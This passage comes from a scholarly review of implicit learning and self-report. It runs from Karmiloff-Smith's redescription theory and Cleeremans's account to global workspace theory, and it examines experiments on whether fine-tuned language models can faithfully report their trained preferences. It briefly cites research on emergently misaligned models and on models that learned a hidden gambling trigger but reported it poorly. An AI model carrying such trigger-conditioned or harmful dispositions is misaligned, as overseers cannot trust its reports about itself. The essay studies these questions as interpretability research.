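The original procedure survives all this and can still run. Karmiloff-Smith describes the division between the last two levels as speculative.

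In French, "un mouchoir" can mean "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". On this account, a young child first learns two separate procedures that happen to produce the same word, "un", and uses both correctly. Later the child still says "un mouchoir" for "a handkerchief" but starts to say the incorrect "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief". Karmiloff-Smith takes the mistake as a sign that the child has unconsciously begun to relate the two uses. The extra "de" helps the child keep them apart. Eventually the child drops the "de" and sounds the same as before, but now has one word with several linked uses.

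Children go through this process separately for each thing they learn, whatever their age, so the same child may have finished it for one word and barely started it for another. It begins when the child can already say something like "un mouchoir" correctly and be understood, so failure cannot explain the change. John Marshall and John Morton proposed in 1978 that awareness of language comes from detecting errors. Karmiloff-Smith objected that people would then never become aware of any part of their language they learned without trouble.

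### Corrections that nobody needed

Her evidence comes from 996 remarks by children aged 4 to 12. In about half, the children corrected their own speech. For example, a seven-year-old looking at a single pen said "a pen", then changed it to "the pen". Nobody could have misunderstood "a pen", so the child must have been sensitive to the suggestion in "a" that there are other pens. The rest were explanations, mostly answers to questions such as "Why did you say 'the'?" One nine-year-old explained that the speaker would have said "a biscuit" if there had been a lot of them.

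The table gives the percentage of corrections, and of explanations, that reflected such contrasts between words.

| Age | Corrections | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 28 | 0 |
| 6 | 58 | 3 |
| 7 | 84 | 5 |
| 8 | 82 | 15 |
| 9 | 97 | 48 |
| 10 | 100 | 37 |
| 11 to 12 | 92 | 77 |

The difference between the two columns at age seven is too large to dismiss just because they measure slightly different things. A "why" question is a harder test than a spontaneous correction, and a child who gives a simpler reason may still know the better one.

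Some of the early explanations were confabulations. In one task, children had to work out from the choice of article whether the experimenter was talking to a boy doll or a girl doll. A four-year-old said it must be the boy "because boys like to play with cars", although both dolls had cars. Karmiloff-Smith included explanations only from children who had done the task correctly, so this child had probably used the article without knowing it.

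### Blocks that balance in a house

An explicit theory can also be worse than the skill it replaces. Karmiloff-Smith asked children aged 4 to 9 to balance blocks on a narrow support. Some blocks were heavier at one end, but the 6- and 7-year-olds kept trying to balance every block at its middle. When she asked the same children to build a house with the same blocks, they balanced them all. She argues that children who are thinking about balance apply a theory that things balance in the middle, while those thinking about the house rely on how the block feels, as younger children do. If an experimenter asked these children how to balance a block, they would presumably state the theory and misdescribe their own skill.

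Some knowledge may never become statable. Adults cannot say why they use "she" instead of "the girl" at a given point in a story. In a pilot study, adults said they made such choices to avoid ambiguity, even where nothing was ambiguous. Karmiloff-Smith suggests that the mind keeps these decisions unconscious because conscious access would slow speech.

People can also state a rule without having redescribed a skill. Children who learn principles of arithmetic from a teacher may recite them perfectly and then break them when they calculate, like the opponent in Ryle's chess example. So being able to state a rule doesn't prove that the statement came from the skill.

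### Objections to redescription

The theory is hard to refute. Karmiloff-Smith accepts that many of the internal changes leave no visible sign, so a child who never says anything like "un de mouchoir" is not evidence against the theory. The theory also gives no independent measure of when a skill has become stable enough to trigger the change.

Carassa and Tirassa argue that the model is really about how people use knowledge, not how the mind represents it. The block study makes this a reasonable worry, because the children had the same blocks and presumably the same knowledge both times, and only their goal differed. They may have encoded what they knew about balance in two ways, or just applied the same knowledge differently.

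Karin Böhme's study of German children is hard to reconcile with the claim that mastery leads to awareness. She tested their grasp of possessives and grammatical gender twice, five months apart. Children who showed more awareness the first time tended to perform better the second time, but good performance the first time predicted neither awareness nor performance later. Karmiloff-Smith replies that Böhme's questions prompted the awareness, which children may develop differently on their own.

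### Where a network's learning ends

The neural network researcher James McClelland trained a small network to predict which side of a balance scale would go down. Its predictions, like children's, depended at first only on the number of weights and later also on their distance from the center. In *Representational Redescription*, McClelland (2021) recalls that Karmiloff-Smith told him after a talk in 1987 that he had explained the implicit part of learning but missed the more important part. She and the philosopher Andy Clark made this point in print in 1993, arguing that a network finishes learning once it has good implicit representations, whereas a child at that point is only ready to start redescribing them.

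McClelland accepts the criticism and describes work with Andrew Lampinen, published in 2020, that partly answers it. A network's skill is normally stored only in its connection weights. In Lampinen's design, an intermediate network translates a pattern of activation into those weights. The pattern is a more explicit version of the skill, and another network can operate on it. Lampinen trained a network to turn the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it. After training on some games, it could do the same for others, much as a person who plays well can lose on purpose.

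But Lampinen set up the extra networks and chose what they should learn. In McClelland's view, human learners start this process themselves, and he knew of no network that did. Lampinen also used language to specify the pattern directly, which is the reverse of a self-report, where the system has to put a skill it already has into words.

### Stronger representations and a second network

Axel Cleeremans kept the idea of redescription but explained it as a product of ordinary gradual learning. Cleeremans (2011) starts from the view, set out earlier with Maia, that people cannot directly report knowledge stored in connection weights. A pattern of activation becomes a better candidate for report as it gains strength (more units are active, and more strongly), stability (it lasts longer) and distinctiveness (it overlaps less with similar patterns). Practice improves all three. Early in learning,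 the patterns are too weak to report. Later they are strong enough to report but not yet reliable, and people need to watch what they are doing. With still more practice the skill runs automatically, and people can still become aware of it but seldom need to.

A network can represent a fact well without being able to state it. Cleeremans's example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained in 1986 on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given "Maria" and "wife", it had to answer "Roberto". Nothing in its input marked anyone's nationality, but some of its internal units came to detect it. The network could use this information only to answer questions about relatives. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith called such knowledge "in" the system but not "for" it. Cleeremans proposes that making it statable requires a second network that takes the first one's internal states as input and learns about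 them.

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans built such pairs of networks in *Know thyself* (2010). They modeled experiments in which people bet high or low on each answer. The experiments rely on the assumption that people who know they are right will bet high. In the letter-string model, the first network learned to reproduce legal strings, and the second received the difference between the first network's input and output. The researchers had already trained the second network on random patterns to bet high when input and output matched, so it could judge the first network's accuracy on material that was new to both.

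After short training, the first network was right 72 percent of the time, and the second placed a suitable bet (high on a right answer, low on a wrong one) 56 percent of the time. After long training, the figures were 98 and 65 percent. In the human experiment, telling people the rules raised suitable bets from 49 to about 73 percent, while the experimenters kept accuracy from rising by showing the strings more briefly. The networks' bets, by contrast, improved only along with a large gain in accuracy, so the simulation does not really separate better betting from better answering.

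Pasquali and colleagues also modeled a card game in which people learn to choose the better decks long before they bet sensibly on them. When the second network learned slowly, its bets lagged behind the first network's choices in the same way, but they kept up when it learned fast. The researchers chose these learning speeds, so the result shows only that the account can produce a lag. A good bet, like a confidence rating, also conveys much less than a statement of what one knows.

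### When sequence learners catch on

Some people who practice Nissen and Bullemer's repeating sequence become able to state it. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* (Esser, Lustig and Haider, 2021) reviews evidence that this often happens abruptly. A participant's response times suddenly drop during training, apparently because the participant has stopped waiting for each light and is following a plan. In one study, most people whose times dropped this way could state the sequence afterwards. The cause could still be gradual, because slow learning might have no visible effect until it crosses a threshold.

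The Unexpected Event Hypothesis, which Peter Frensch and colleagues put forward in 2003, offers a different cause. As people practice, their performance changes, and at some point it surprises them. They may press a key before the light comes on, for example. They then look for an explanation, and if a hidden sequence seems plausible, they search for one. Esser and colleagues cite several experiments in support:

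- More people became able to state the sequence when the timing of the task let them press keys early.
- Replacing the sequence partway through training led to more explicit knowledge than the same amount of practice on one sequence.
- Grouping regular trials together, so that people could feel the task becoming easier and harder, worked better than mixing them with random trials. Both groups had the same number of each.
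- Early key presses did not lead to more explicit knowledge when the experimenters supplied another explanation, such as a lapse of attention.
- After a surprising event, people learned a new sequence just as well as the one they had practiced.

The experiment with grouped trials is hard to explain with a purely gradual account, because both groups had equal practice. The result with the new sequence suggests that the search does not draw on implicit knowledge at all. If it did, people should have found a sequence they had practiced more easily than a new one. Haider or Frensch took part in at least four of these five experiments, so independent replications would be useful. Cleeremans's account might explain the results if the second network learned about speed and ease as well as correctness, but nobody had tested that when Esser and colleagues wrote.

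### Skill first, or both together?

Redescription predicts that a person will master a skill, perhaps get temporarily worse at it, and only later be able to describe it. Practicing after mastery should help the person describe the skill sooner, even if it no longer improves performance, but making the person fail should not help.

If Cleeremans is right, people's ability to report what they have learned should improve gradually along with their skill, though it may lag behind. They should be able to tell when they are right before they can say why, and to give partial reports before complete ones. On this account, there is no reason to expect performance to dip.

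Under the Unexpected Event Hypothesis, skill does not have to come before reportable knowledge. A beginner who notices something odd may find the sequence before becoming fast, and an expert whose performance never surprises them may never find it. Two people with the same skill could therefore differ completely in what they can say. The ability to report the sequence should appear suddenly, and performance may then jump because the person can use the knowledge deliberately.

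A delay between skill and report is therefore weak evidence for any one of these accounts. Both the people who wrote instructions for the sugar factory and the French-speaking children showed this delay. But the children's figures are averages for each age, and an average can rise smoothly even if each child's ability to report appears suddenly. Researchers would have to follow individual learners closely to see whether reports emerge gradually or all at once, and whether a dip in performance or a surprise precedes them.

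The accounts also disagree about what a person's report is based on. In redescription, the report derives from the skill itself, with some loss of detail. For Cleeremans, it comes from a second representation that has learned to track the one underlying the skill. If people instead discover the sequence by searching for it, their report may be accurate but have no connection to the implicit knowledge that had been speeding up their responses.

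## Does self-report in models emerge after the skill is mastered?

In at least one language model, accurate self-report came well after the skill it described. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to make choices for 100 invented characters. It learned to choose as the characters would long before it could describe their preferences. The delay is like the one in Karmiloff-Smith's French-speaking children, but what happened inside the model looks less like redescription.

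### Choosing first, reporting later

The task is Plunkett and colleagues' attribute-weight task, and nobody trained the model to report. The researchers inferred each character's weights from 16 of the model's choices and averaged the weights the model stated in 24 separate conversations. Faithfulness is the correlation between the inferred and stated weights. Decision performance is the correlation between the inferred weights and the random weights the researchers gave the character. Both figures are averages over the characters.

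After 1,000 training steps, or about 320 choices per character, decision performance was 0.82 and faithfulness only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. (As with the earlier results on this task, a model that got only the direction of every preference right could score about as well as 0.83.)

Faithfulness was moderate before training, collapsed early on, and then recovered. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the untrained model used common sense both to choose and to report, since most people want a quiet washing machine. If so, faithfulness could have collapsed because training replaced the model's common-sense choices with arbitrary ones before its reports changed to match, without the model losing any ability to describe itself.

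The smaller Qwen3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, soon chose about as well as this one, but their faithfulness never recovered. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters it fell below zero, meaning that they tended to state higher weights for attributes that counted for less in their choices. A model with no information about its preferences would score about zero, so these reports did contain information, but it was reversed, and nobody has explained why.

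It is unclear how common the delay is. The researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings for the 32-billion-parameter model and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. None of their 15 runs with Google's Gemma 4 models showed the delay. In each run, either the two measures rose together or faithfulness stayed low. The only runs that became faithful used the larger Gemma model, which has 31 billion parameters.

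*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) also found no delay. Models that became harmful through fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, and these descriptions shifted back when further training made the models safer. But the paper compared models between stages of training, so it could have missed a short delay within a stage.

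### Where the preference is stored

The adapter that Atkinson and colleagues trained makes corrections in all 64 layers of the model. To find out which layers held the preferences, they removed the corrections one group of layers at a time, once starting from the first layer and once from the last. They noted the layer at which the model's choices and reports had changed halfway. The halfway point came five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one, so the preferences had apparently moved toward the front of the model.

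This fits their hypothesis that a model can report a preference only if training stores it early enough for the model's existing verbalizing mechanisms to use. A preference stored too late can still influence the model's choice between "A" and "B", but those mechanisms can't use it. The hypothesis addresses what earlier storage makes possible, but not why the preferences move.

The two checkpoints differ in many ways besides location, so the researchers also set the location directly by choosing which layers to train. The 14-billion-parameter model could not report faithfully when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became markedly more faithful, and its decision performance still reached at least 0.75. The smaller adapter alone doesn't explain this improvement, because training only the later layers also makes the adapter smaller,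 and faithfulness was then about zero or negative. This experiment is the best evidence for the hypothesis, although it used only one model.

It also suggests a partial explanation for the negative scores. Training may store a faithful version of the preferences in early layers and an unfaithful one in late layers, and the smaller models may contain only the unfaithful one. Atkinson and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

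### Do choices and reports use the same weights?

A report may be accurate and still be a confabulation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that bypassing remains possible in this task, meaning that the report could come from a separately stored belief. Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked for a common cause of choices and reports.

The researchers froze the two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model and briefly trained a very small adapter on top of each, for a single character that neither checkpoint had seen. They made 32 such pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned from the same data and chose well, but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported faithfully.

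Next, they used a method called attribution patching. They turned each small adapter up from off to on in seven steps and estimated how much each of its components contributed to the model's choice. Then they did the same for the numbers in its report. Attribution similarity measures how well the two sets of scores match:

similarity = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

Here *a*ᵢ is the score of component *i* for choosing and *b*ᵢ is its score for reporting. Suppose three components score 3, 4 and 0 for choosing. If they score 4, 3 and 0 for reporting, the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If they instead score 0, 0 and 5 for reporting, the similarity is 0, because the two tasks rely on different components.

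| | Unfaithful models | Faithful models |
|---|---|---|
| Most important layer for choosing | 49 | 38 |
| Most important layer for reporting | 38 | 38 |
| Average attribution similarity | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The difference in similarity was 0.26 (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). The layer results fit the hypothesis well. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups, so the reporting mechanisms seem to have stayed in place while the preference moved 11 layers closer to them.

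Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them by intervening on the adapters. They ranked the weight matrices in each small adapter by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful models needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many matrices as unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that faithful models' choices and reports rely on some of the same weights.

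This result is weaker evidence that sharing weights makes a report faithful. Every faithful model was built on one checkpoint and every unfaithful model on the other, so some other difference between the checkpoints might have produced the result. A comparison within one model avoids this problem. At step 1,000, the model reported some characters' preferences much better than others. Attribution similarity was higher for the characters whose preferences it reported better, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

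The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method cannot yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with low similarity might be a correct confabulator.

### One vector for choosing and describing

A model may be able to report simpler habits without their first having to move elsewhere in it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model on several of the tasks described earlier, including the lotteries, the hidden cities and the unnamed functions. They put an adapter in a single layer and recorded the vector it added to the model's activations at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along the same line, which means the adapter did much the same thing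 whatever the text was about.

In models that had learned to choose safely, the words most closely aligned with this vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in other languages, along with the apparently unrelated "clarinet". Wang and colleagues got similar results when they trained a vector directly, without the adapter. They propose that the model already represents caution and that many of its processes use this representation, which would explain how one vector can change both choices and self-descriptions. If so, accurate self-report doesn't require a second stage of learning.

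The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with the idea that a model can report a skill better when the skill is stored in early layers. The best single layer for an adapter was layer 22 for the lotteries, layer 15 for a hidden city and layer 2 for a function, all in the first half of the model. Bozoukov and colleagues used other models and also found the best layers in the first half. When Wang and colleagues put adapters in every layer, the model almost entirely failed to identify the city or the function. They suspect that these larger adapters fitted the training examples too closely. Another possible explanation, given what happened in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, is that the skill was stored in layers too late for the model to report it.

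A single vector does not explain every result. The vectors for cities and functions had no obvious meaning, and repeating the functions training from a different random starting point produced quite different vectors. Models also learned, with almost perfect accuracy, to gamble only when a trigger was present, but they were worse than the untrained model at reporting that they had a trigger. It is also hard to see how one vector could give 100 characters different preferences about washing machines.

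### Storage can also be too early

Research on ordinary facts suggests that "early enough" is not quite the right condition. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models new facts, such as that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets it. The models could recall nearly every fact separately. But when a question required combining two of them, such as which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right only 12.4 percent of the time.

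The researchers then copied the model's own activations for the question's subject from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 50.4 percent. Copying activations from an unrelated fact raised it only to 19.4 percent, so most of the gain came from moving the right information. The best layers to copy from were either early or late, and the best to copy to were in the middle, so a fact can be stored in layers that are too early as well as too late.

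This fits the results on preferences, since layer 38 of 64 is just past the middle and the 14-billion-parameter model did best when training changed only its first 10 to 20 layers out of 40. But Dai and colleagues studied reasoning about facts, and nobody has moved a preference between layers in this way to see whether the model can then report it. (Whether the middle layers work like a global workspace is a question for later.)

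Letting the model reason in writing before answering raised its accuracy on the two-fact questions to 39.0 percent. This may be because everything a model writes goes back in at the first layer, which gives information from late layers another chance to reach the middle ones. The same thing could explain why faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, and the early collapse largely disappeared, when Atkinson and colleagues tested their 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched on.

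Perhaps, then, the model could report its preferences all along, but only by working them out in several steps. But the model also reasoned before making its choices, so early in training it may have used common sense both to choose and to report its preferences, as the untrained model probably did. The result also comes from a single run.

### Does this count as redescription?

As in Karmiloff-Smith's theory, the model could perform the task before it could describe what it was doing, and the information moved to where another process could use it. Several other parts of the theory fit the model less well.

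In the theory, success starts the process. But the model was still learning when its reports improved. Its decision performance was rising from 0.82 to 0.92, so ordinary error correction could have moved the preferences. Dai and colleagues found that success can instead stop such movement. Once a model has memorized a fact, its errors become too small to drive further change, and the fact sometimes stays in layers where the model cannot reason with it.

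Redescription also has to change the format of the knowledge. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* describes it as recoding "more analytically in a different format". The layer experiments show that the knowledge changes location, but nobody has checked whether its format changes too. It may, because a choice requires only a total for each option, whereas a report requires five separate weights. An experimenter could test this by trying to read the five weights from the model's activations at each checkpoint.

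According to the theory, the original procedure survives and can still run. But removing the early layers made the faithful checkpoint's choices deteriorate several layers sooner than the unfaithful checkpoint's. If the unfaithful checkpoint's late-layer version of the preferences had survived intact, the faithful checkpoint's choices should have held up at least as well. The preferences therefore seem to have moved rather than been copied.

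Nothing in these experiments shows a model starting to reflect on its own skill, as McClelland thinks human learners do. The researchers kept training the model on choices, and its self-reports improved as a side effect.

### Is Cleeremans's account a better fit?

These experiments involved only the ordinary gradual learning that Cleeremans relies on. His account is also compatible with both the Gemma runs in which skill and report improved together and the lag in Qwen.

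However, stronger representations alone do not explain the models' self-reports. The 14-billion-parameter model chose well after training on all its layers but still could not report its preferences. Restricting the training to early layers improved its reports. Cleeremans's account would need to add that report also depends on where in the network the representations are.

His account also requires a second network that learns about the first. In one of his simulations, the first network learned to recognize digits while the second learned to bet on whether each answer was right. The bets were good at first but fell to chance after 40 of the 200 rounds of training, just as the first network was starting to master the digits. They then improved again. The shape of this curve closely resembles the collapse and recovery of faithfulness in Qwen.

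But the causes are different. The second network did well at first because it always bet low while the first network was nearly always wrong, and it got worse when betting low stopped being safe. The researchers also trained it to bet, whereas nobody trained Qwen to report. Cleeremans also argues that the redescriptions that matter for awareness should lie outside the causal chain that produces the performance, but in the faithful models, choices and reports shared more of their causes.

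Cleeremans's prediction of gradual change therefore fits better than redescription does, but there is no evidence yet for his second network. A model's existing language mechanisms might serve as that network, although they developed mainly by learning from human text rather than by observing the model's own states. It is also uncertain whether each report emerged gradually, because the published curves average over many characters and, like the children's averages, could hide sudden changes. Tracking each character separately through training would settle this.

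## What does global workspace theory say about which knowledge can be reported?

Karmiloff-Smith and Cleeremans both attribute people's ability to report knowledge to changes in the knowledge itself. Global workspace theory places more emphasis on whether the knowledge can enter the shared store that speech draws on.

### From many processes to one content

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. He pictured the brain as a collection of specialized processes that work in parallel, largely independently and without consciousness. These processes can be very complex. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, point out that practiced readers recognize words without effort, although this takes a lot of computation. People have to work out 21 − 8 consciously, even though it takes very little computation. Practice has built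 a dedicated pathway for reading but not for that subtraction.

A task with no dedicated pathway requires several processes to cooperate, and the workspace makes this possible. Pieces of information compete to enter the workspace, which broadcasts the one that wins to the other processes. For example, a driver who notices the fuel light can mention it, remember it and plan a stop. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, contrast the driver with the car, whose sensor also detects the low fuel but whose signal reaches no other system, even if the navigation system has every gas station on its map.

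Dehaene, Naccache and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that Baars's workspace is a network of neurons with long connections. These neurons are found in many brain regions, but especially in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The network links perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. It broadcasts information in its original format, so the brain does not have to re-encode it first, as it would in redescription.

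Information enters the workspace suddenly. A specialized process sends signals to the workspace, which sends back signals that strengthen the process. If activity passes a certain threshold, this loop sustains itself and activity spreads across the brain, an event called ignition; otherwise, the activity dies away. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the search for a workspace in language models, say ignition occurs about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears.

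The workspace also has limited capacity, so one piece of information can keep another out. In the attentional blink, people who notice one target in a rapid series often fail to see a second one that follows soon after.

Dehaene, Lau and Kouider distinguish two things that people call consciousness. C1, or global availability, means that information has entered the workspace and can guide speech, memory and planning. C2, or self-monitoring, means that a system obtains information about its own processing, such as how likely it is to be right. Either can occur without the other. Typists slow down after some mistakes that they do not consciously notice, which is self-monitoring without global availability. Conversely, someone can describe a false memory in detail with no accurate sense of how unreliable it is. People need both to tell someone else how confident they are, because the result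 of self-monitoring has to enter the workspace.

### Access and experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a person can use it in reasoning, deliberate action and speech. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience feels like. Block suspects that people experience more than they can report, and experiments by George Sperling seem to support this. Sperling flashed an array of letters and then signaled which row to report. People could report the row but not the whole array, although they said they had seen all of it.

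Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006) reply in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* that people overestimate how much they see. Viewers who claim to see a whole scene often miss a large change in it. The researchers argue that people feel they see everything because they can turn their attention to any part of the scene.

Explaining reports does not require settling this dispute, because an experience that never became available to speech would not affect what a person says. Only access consciousness therefore matters for the comparison with language models.

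### Why content may fail to enter

Dehaene and colleagues list several reasons why information in the brain may be unavailable for report:

| Kind of content | What the brain is doing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal | Weak activity dies away quickly | A strong enough signal |
| Preconscious | Activity is strong, but attention is elsewhere | Attention |
| Disconnected | Activity is strong but has no two-way link to the workspace | A connection |
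| Distributed | The information is spread over many cells | A group of cells that stands for it |
| Latent | The information exists only in the strengths of connections | Any activity that stands for it |

A subliminal word stays invisible even to someone who is looking for it. A preconscious word, such as the second target in the attentional blink, would become visible if the person attended to it in time. The brain keeps it available for only a few hundred milliseconds.

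The visual pathway that guides the hand carries disconnected information. When an illusion makes two equally long objects look different, people who reach for them quickly still open their fingers to the right width. If they have to wait briefly after the objects disappear, their grip begins to follow the illusion. The accurate information can guide an immediate movement but does not last through a delay.

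For example, all the information needed to identify a face is distributed across cells early in the visual system, but nobody sees the face unless later areas extract that information.

Dehaene and colleagues suggest that latent knowledge, which is stored in neural connections, may explain some implicit learning. But all long-term knowledge is latent when it is not in use, including the fact that Paris is the capital of France, so being latent does not by itself make knowledge unreportable. When someone asks for the capital of France, the connections produce activity that represents Paris, and that activity can enter the workspace and be reported. Knowledge remains unreportable if its connections only ever produce activity that represents something else.

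### The feeling that a string is right

For example, suppose a participant who has studied strings from the small grammar described earlier now sees MTTV. Practice has strengthened the connections that process MT, TT and TV, so the string is easy to process, and this ease produces a signal that the string is familiar. If the signal is strong enough and the participant attends to it, it enters the workspace, and the participant can say "that looks right" and choose accordingly.

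No activity in the participant's brain represents the rule that M leads to state 2, so the workspace cannot broadcast it, however hard the participant introspects. Dehaene and Naccache give the same explanation for why native speakers cannot state the rules of their grammar.

The letter pairs are an intermediate case. They are on the screen, so the participant can attend to TT and notice that it looks familiar. This may be why people recognize pairs in a list but seldom mention them when asked for rules. Attending to a pair lets the brain broadcast it, but an open question about the grammar doesn't direct attention to any pair.

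The theory also explains why people can sometimes report the steps of their own thinking. Someone multiplying 32 by 47 can list the smaller multiplications because the goal and each intermediate result are active while they work, but they cannot say how they know that 2 times 7 is 14. People's reports of their methods should therefore be most reliable for slow, step-by-step reasoning, which is also the kind of reasoning for which Ericsson and Simon defended such reports.

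Latent knowledge can become reportable. Dehaene and colleagues expect that when children become aware of the separate sounds in words, some of their neurons will have come to represent those sounds. A participant could also notice that they keep accepting strings with repeated letters and infer a rule. That rule can enter the workspace, but it is inferred from the participant's own behavior, so it may not match the knowledge that guided their choices.

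### Evidence for ignition

In an attentional-blink experiment that Dehaene and colleagues describe, the brain's visual response to a word was almost the same for about 180 milliseconds whether or not people saw the word. After that, strong activity in prefrontal and parietal areas distinguished the words they saw from the ones they missed. A strong visual response is therefore not enough for someone to report a word.

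Recordings from single cells in patients also suggest a threshold. One cell that responded to pictures of the World Trade Center hardly fired when a picture appeared for only 33 milliseconds. At 66 milliseconds or more, it fired strongly, but mainly when the patient recognized the picture. According to Dehaene and Naccache's 2026 commentary, brain responses to stimuli exactly at the threshold also fall into two groups, with few in between.

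Dehaene and Naccache's earlier paper cites a study of the repeating-sequence task, the closest of these experiments to implicit learning. In that 1995 study, Scott Grafton and colleagues found that a large network centered on the right prefrontal cortex was active only in people who had become aware of the sequence.

Critics object that people attend to, repeat and memorize what they consciously see, and that these extra processes may cause the prefrontal activity. The attentional-blink experiment partly addresses this objection, because participants made similar responses whether or not they saw the word. The sequence study is still open to it, because people who know the sequence can also plan ahead. The objection matters less for a theory of report than for a theory of experience, because attending to something and holding it in memory may be part of what makes it reportable.

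### The 2025 test in *Nature*

Mudrik (2025) cites evidence that an experiment's methods predict which theory of consciousness it will support, regardless of its results. To avoid this problem, defenders of two theories agreed on predictions in advance and had neutral researchers handle the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome. Integrated information theory, the rival to global workspace theory, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself and locates it mainly toward the back of the brain.

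The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and one and a half seconds. The researchers measured brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and electrodes inside the skull. They tested three predictions of workspace theory:

- **The prefrontal cortex should carry the contents of consciousness.** It did so for some. From the electrodes there, a computer program could tell faces from objects with about 70 percent accuracy, compared with over 95 percent from electrodes at the back of the brain. But the prefrontal electrodes did not reveal which way a face was pointing, although those at the back did.
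- **The prefrontal cortex should ignite when a picture appears and again when it disappears.** Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but in the main analysis none showed both responses.
- **The prefrontal cortex should briefly synchronize with areas specialized for faces or objects.** The measure chosen in advance did not show this at the predicted time. A second, exploratory measure did.

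Integrated information theory did no better overall. Some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown, as predicted, but the sustained synchronization that the theory requires did not appear.

Workspace theory's clearest failure is the missing brain response when a picture disappears. The theory predicts a response then because the disappearance changes what a person is conscious of. But Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested claims about where and when broadcasting happens in the brain, which defenders could revise while keeping the central idea. The experiment also did not compare reportable with unreportable information, because participants could see every picture.

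The result on face direction is more relevant to reports. Participants could presumably have said which way a face was pointing, but nobody asked them to. Perhaps areas outside the prefrontal cortex broadcast that information, or perhaps it was preconscious and would have reached the prefrontal cortex if participants had needed it. The second explanation would protect the theory, but it implies that people were not conscious of the direction of a face they were looking straight at.

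Defenders of workspace theory have published their own interpretation, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan further tests in monkeys and mice.

### Following an instruction nobody saw

Workspace theory also predicts that once people have consciously prepared a task, they can apply it to something they do not see. For example, people sorting numbers into those above and below five respond faster to a visible number if an unseen number just before it belongs in the same group. But the theory predicts that an unseen instruction cannot set up a new task.

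François Ric and Dominique Muller reported an exception in 2012. They flashed the word "add" too briefly for people to see, followed by an unseen pair of digits such as 2 and 3. People then responded faster to a visible 5, but not when the unseen instruction was "represent". To produce this effect, the brain would have to read the instruction, remember it for the rest of the trial and apply it, all unconsciously.

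In *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, Tal and Mudrik (2024) failed to replicate the finding in two experiments with three times as many trials. The first experiment tested 269 people but excluded more than half, many because they could detect the hidden stimuli or had too few usable trials. When they applied only the exclusion rule set in advance, 195 people remained and the conclusion was the same.

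The failure to replicate does not prove that such unconscious arithmetic is impossible, but it removes the most direct evidence against the prediction. Other experiments found that unseen cues influence which task people prepare, and Dehaene, Lau and Kouider accept such effects. But most of those experiments used symbols that people had already seen consciously, or added a visible instruction. So the original prediction was too broad, but it probably holds for new verbal instructions.

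### Higher-order theories

Higher-order theories hold that people are aware of a mental content only if they also represent themselves as having it (summarized in Costea, Jurchiș and colleagues, 2022, *Implicit and explicit learning of socio-emotional information in a dynamic interaction*). To report a state as their own, people would need this second representation as well as a broadcast. There is some evidence that the second representation is separate, since inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex can impair judgments about how good a memory is while leaving the memory intact.

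Zoltan Dienes and Ryan Scott distinguish judgment knowledge, which is knowing whether a particular string is legal, from structural knowledge, which is knowing the regularities that make it legal or not. A participant who is confident that MTTV is legal but cannot explain why has conscious judgment knowledge and unconscious structural knowledge. The two theories can agree about this case.

Global workspace theory and higher-order theories may disagree about a participant who gives the right answer but sincerely calls it a guess. On workspace theory, the familiarity signal was probably too weak to enter the workspace and influenced the choice from outside it. A higher-order theorist can say that the signal did enter, but that the participant did not represent themselves as knowing anything. Both explanations are consistent with the participant's report of guessing, so the guessing criterion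 cannot decide between them.

Under global workspace theory, a disposition would be unreportable if no brain activity represents it, or if the activity representing it cannot reach the workspace. A preference that people overlook only because they are attending to something else is still reportable. Under higher-order theories, a disposition would also be unreportable if its effects reach the workspace but the person does not represent themselves as having it. A gambler in this position could explain at length why a particular bet is good, but could not say "I like taking risks".

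## Do transformers contain something like a global workspace?

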